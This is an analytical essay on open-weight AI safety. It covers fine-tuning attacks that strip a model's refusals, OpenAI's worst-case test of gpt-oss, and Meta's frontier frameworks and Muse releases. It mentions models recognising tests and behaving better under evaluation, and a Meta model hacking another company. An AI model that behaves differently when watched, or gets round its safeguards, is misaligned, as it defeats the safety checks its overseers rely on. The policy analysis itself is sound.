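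The developer has to choose a defence before release, and attackers can study it for as long as they like afterwards. *Open Technical Problems* accepts that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make that fine-tuning burdensome. It isn't clear that anyone has managed this. Even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

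### What a stripped model adds

LeCun would answer that a model stripped of its safeguards adds little danger. OpenAI tested a version of that claim before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing, and used the company's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

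They first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusal rates close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. They compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

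In OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In tests by the outside group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability, and no model could break into OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

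Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it declined to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline on those questions, though it remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Refusals did not affect the original model's hacking scores, because it never refused those test tasks.

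For the models of August 2025, this is decent evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little. OpenAI was evaluating a model it wanted to release, but it tested for the right thing, which other developers mostly had not. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also tested only the model, without an uplift study of people using it.

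The conclusion will also soon be out of date. The research group FAR.AI found in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that removing the safeguards from larger Llama 3 models exposes greater dangerous abilities. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High risk in biology. If open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, an open model of similar ability was due in the first half of 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should weigh a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond earlier models, and thought that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

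In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published tests of this kind before release. For models without such tests, the claim that a version with its safeguards removed would add little danger was an assumption.

### Harm outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measured harm in the world, and Gade and colleagues said they did not know how much damage Llama 2 could do. The clearest evidence of real harm concerns images. According to *Open Technical Problems*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but the number of models online with their safeguards removed is weak evidence about crime, just as the number of Llama Guard downloads is weak evidence about safety.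 Many people may want a model that doesn't refuse so they can write violent fiction or ask blunt medical questions.

The lack of documented cases isn't very reassuring either. Someone who runs a model without safeguards at home leaves no record with any company, so investigators might never trace even a serious harm to the model. Police and security firms could help by recording which models they find on suspects' machines. Researchers could also repeat the uplift studies using a current open model with its safeguards removed.

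## Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its release decisions since

Nobody can recall released weights, so the decision to release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they test their most capable models and when they will withhold one or stop developing it.

### A late start that met the deadline

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025. Anthropic had already published its first rules of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

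In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta published its framework a week before the summit opened, and Microsoft and Amazon published theirs a few days after Meta.

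It is therefore fair to call Meta a "late adopter" compared with its three main rivals, though it did not break a promise. The delay mattered in practice because Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, after signing the commitments but before publishing any thresholds. Because Meta gives its weights away, it arguably needed such rules sooner than its rivals did.

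### Stop, withhold or release

Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes in two fields, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, it wrote threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause it. It then sorted models into three levels by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario.

One scenario was a fully automated attack on a company network with up-to-date defences, for much less than criminals charge for such work. If a model made a criminal far better at several steps of this attack but couldn't complete it, Meta would call that "significant uplift" and rate the model high risk. It would not release the model, and would limit access to a core research team while it tried to reduce the risk to moderate.

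A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" the whole attack and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. Meta would then stop development and limit access to a few experts. A model that gave no significant uplift was moderate, and Meta could release it.

Meta could go ahead at both the "stop development" and "do not release" levels once it had reduced the risk enough, so the labels sound more final than the procedures are. At the critical level, Meta would also check whether another barrier still stood between the scenario and a real catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario for that barrier and assess the model again. This is partly reasonable, because completing one stage of an attack is not the same as causing a disaster, but it also lets a company change the threshold after a model has crossed it.

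Meta conceded that evaluators could not yet put definite numbers on uplift. Outsiders therefore had no figure to check a rating against. Senior managers would approve the final assessment, with advice from outside experts where appropriate.

### A test that weakens as rivals catch up

The framework covered only outcomes that were "net new", meaning nobody could bring them about at the same scale or cost "with existing tools and resources". The definition did not exclude other companies' AI models from those tools.

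This means the rules would demand less as dangerous models became more common. If one company releases an open model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, and a second company then trains an equally dangerous model, an attacker could already use the first. The second company can therefore argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable anything and that the outcome is no longer net new.

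Meta could reply that withholding the second model would protect hardly anyone while denying its benefits to everybody else. This marginal-risk argument is sound if the first model is as capable and anyone can download it. It is much weaker if the first model is closed, because its developer can still monitor users and close accounts. The "net new" criterion did not distinguish between open and closed models.

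The scenarios also had gaps. Meta's first tests checked whether a model had all the capabilities a scenario required, so a model that lacked one could pass, even though an attacker might supply the missing skill or get it from another program. The hacking scenario described a network with the best available defences, so a model that could break into an ordinary hospital but not a well-defended bank would not have met the description.

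### The second version

In April 2026 Meta renamed its rules the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous". The table compares the levels in the two versions.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop only with mitigations. |
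| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". The new test, substantial contribution, is easier to meet, so it should cover more models. The change matters most at the critical level, because "significant uplift" had already meant something similar at the high level.

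The new version also largely fixes the "net new" criterion. Meta now asks whether someone could cause the outcome with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer weakens the test. The hacking scenario now assumes defences typical of the kind of network under attack, so it would cover an ordinary hospital. Meta also says it may test what a model can do alongside other models.

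The new version drops "stop development", which weakens the framework in one way, because the first version made a pause the default. But the new conditions for continuing are fairly strict on paper. Meta must have defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, whereas the first version required only that it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Elsewhere the new version requires only that risks be "within acceptable levels", which Meta defines.

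Meta added a third field, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The framework concentrates on two ways this could begin. Meta might become unable to judge a model's safety before deployment, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Or Meta might become unable to monitor the model in use.

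Meta now gives some numbers that outsiders can check. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its risk from automated hacking moderate or lower. If the model solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and won't deploy the model until it has run harder tests. For biology, Meta's example of an acceptable result for a model above the moderate level is safe answers to at least 80% of dangerous requests on a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks on the safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the dangerous requests when testers use those attacks.

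Meta makes its release decisions internally, and no outside body can block them. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a deployment, and the chief AI officer supervises the director. Meta's board has general oversight, and employees can report breaches anonymously.

The most important change for open models is that Meta says it will test their safeguards against adversaries who can change a model's behaviour through further training. It applies the same standard to closed models that customers can fine-tune. Before releasing weights, Meta will also train the model in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an attacker could make it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

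Taken literally, these rules make it hard for Meta to release a high-risk model openly. Such a model needs safeguards that bring its risk down to moderate and withstand retraining. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning cut refusal rates to 2% or less, far below the 40% in Meta's biology example, so safety training alone would almost certainly fail. Meta would need a safeguard that is harder to undo, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or a model that isn't dangerous enough to need one. However, this conclusion depends heavily on whether the 40% figure applies after fine-tuning or only to hostile prompts, which the framework does not state.

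### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released the first Muse model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, alongside the new rules. It did not release the weights, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, its assistant. That judgement doesn't apply to an open release, because Meta controls the external safeguards in its assistant.

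Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training, and guardrails around the model. Of these, only the filtering would have been hard to undo in an open release. For hacking and loss of control, Meta relied on its finding that Muse Spark lacked the abilities or tendencies that Meta's scenarios required. The finding about tendencies needs some caution because Apollo Research, an outside group that tested a version close to launch, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. Muse Spark also sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was testing it.

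Meta followed with Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 100 pages and includes interviews with the model about its training and deployment.

In August Meta openly released a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which the framework did not cover. The framework applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also applies to models that are probably more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without mitigations. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer fell outside this definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark.

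Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three fields. It ran new tests only in chemistry and biology. For hacking and loss of control, it inferred the rating from Muse Spark, which was broadly stronger and had received the same rating in those two fields. The inference is reasonable, but a Meta model hacked another company that summer, which was a good reason to run the tests.

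The biology results support the decision to release Glimmer. It scored 80.2% on questions about laboratory procedures, against 75.8% for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 and 81.9% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. On a test of practical virology it scored 37.0%, against 43.5% for Gemma 4 and 48.0% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did better on all six tests, and Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Four months earlier, Meta had removed this kind of comparison with rival models from its "net new" criterion. Meta also tested Glimmer on the particular obstacles that stop real attackers and again rated the risk moderate or lower. The card does not mention any attempt to retrain the model for harm.

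Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the next release, Muse Spark 1.3, came out in early September and that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. Constantin noted that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models, so the Act gave Meta little reason to open this one.

On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, through its own service for developers. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, cited security and performance. Keeping the best model closed is consistent with the caution Zuckerberg expressed in 2025, but also with protecting a commercial lead, and the choice alone can't show which reason mattered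 more.

### What the release of Muse Spark Open relied on

Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched in August. The release is the hardest case so far for Meta's rules. The model specialises in coding and in using other software, and despite its size it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. It shares a base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.3, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming library.

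Meta announced that the model had met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This was the third name for Meta's rules in 20 months, and Meta did not explain in the announcement how the new version differs from the April one. Some of the April commitments may therefore no longer have applied.

A model could meet thresholds like those of April in two ways. It might still pose only a moderate risk after someone removed its refusals and trained it further in biology or hacking. In that case Meta's decision would not depend on the safeguards, and removing them would matter mainly for lesser harms such as fraud. Or the model might be high risk without its safeguards, and Meta might have counted on them to reduce the risk, in which case the release would depend on protections that users can probably remove.

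Meta's announcement doesn't show which of these happened. It doesn't give a risk level before mitigation or any results after hostile fine-tuning, and refers readers to the model card for details. Muse Spark's moderate rating for hacking in April doesn't help much, because Meta improved coding in the later versions.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training so that it would resist misuse, in PyTorch's words, "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta evidently recognised that many users would run the model without external filters, but it compensated by strengthening a built-in safeguard that fine-tuning can remove. This is some evidence that the release depended on the extra training, but not proof. A careful developer might also add such training to a moderate-risk model, and it should help against hostile prompts and protect people who run the model unchanged.

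It probably won't stop someone who is willing to retrain the model. On the day of the release, Meta's PyTorch team also provided software for fine-tuning it. Developers need such software to adapt the model to their own work, but it also makes it easier to train away the refusals. Doing so costs more than it did in the removal experiments, which used far smaller models, but only one group has to pay for it. If Meta filtered the training data of Muse Spark Open as it did for the first Muse Spark, some protection may survive in biology, though probably little in hacking.

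Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". Under the April rules, Meta was to publish a report "in a timely manner" with each release and to update it promptly when a closed model became open. A short delay might satisfy that wording, but a delay matters more with open weights because Meta can't withdraw the model if outside readers find a mistake in the report.

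To settle the question, Meta would have to publish the model's risk level in each field before mitigation, and its scores after Meta's staff had removed its refusals and trained it for the dangerous task. The April framework already committed Meta to such tests before an open release. If the altered model stayed at moderate risk, Meta could defend the release without relying on its safeguards. If it reached high risk, Meta would need to show that the safeguards survive retraining, which no developer has yet done for a model of this size.
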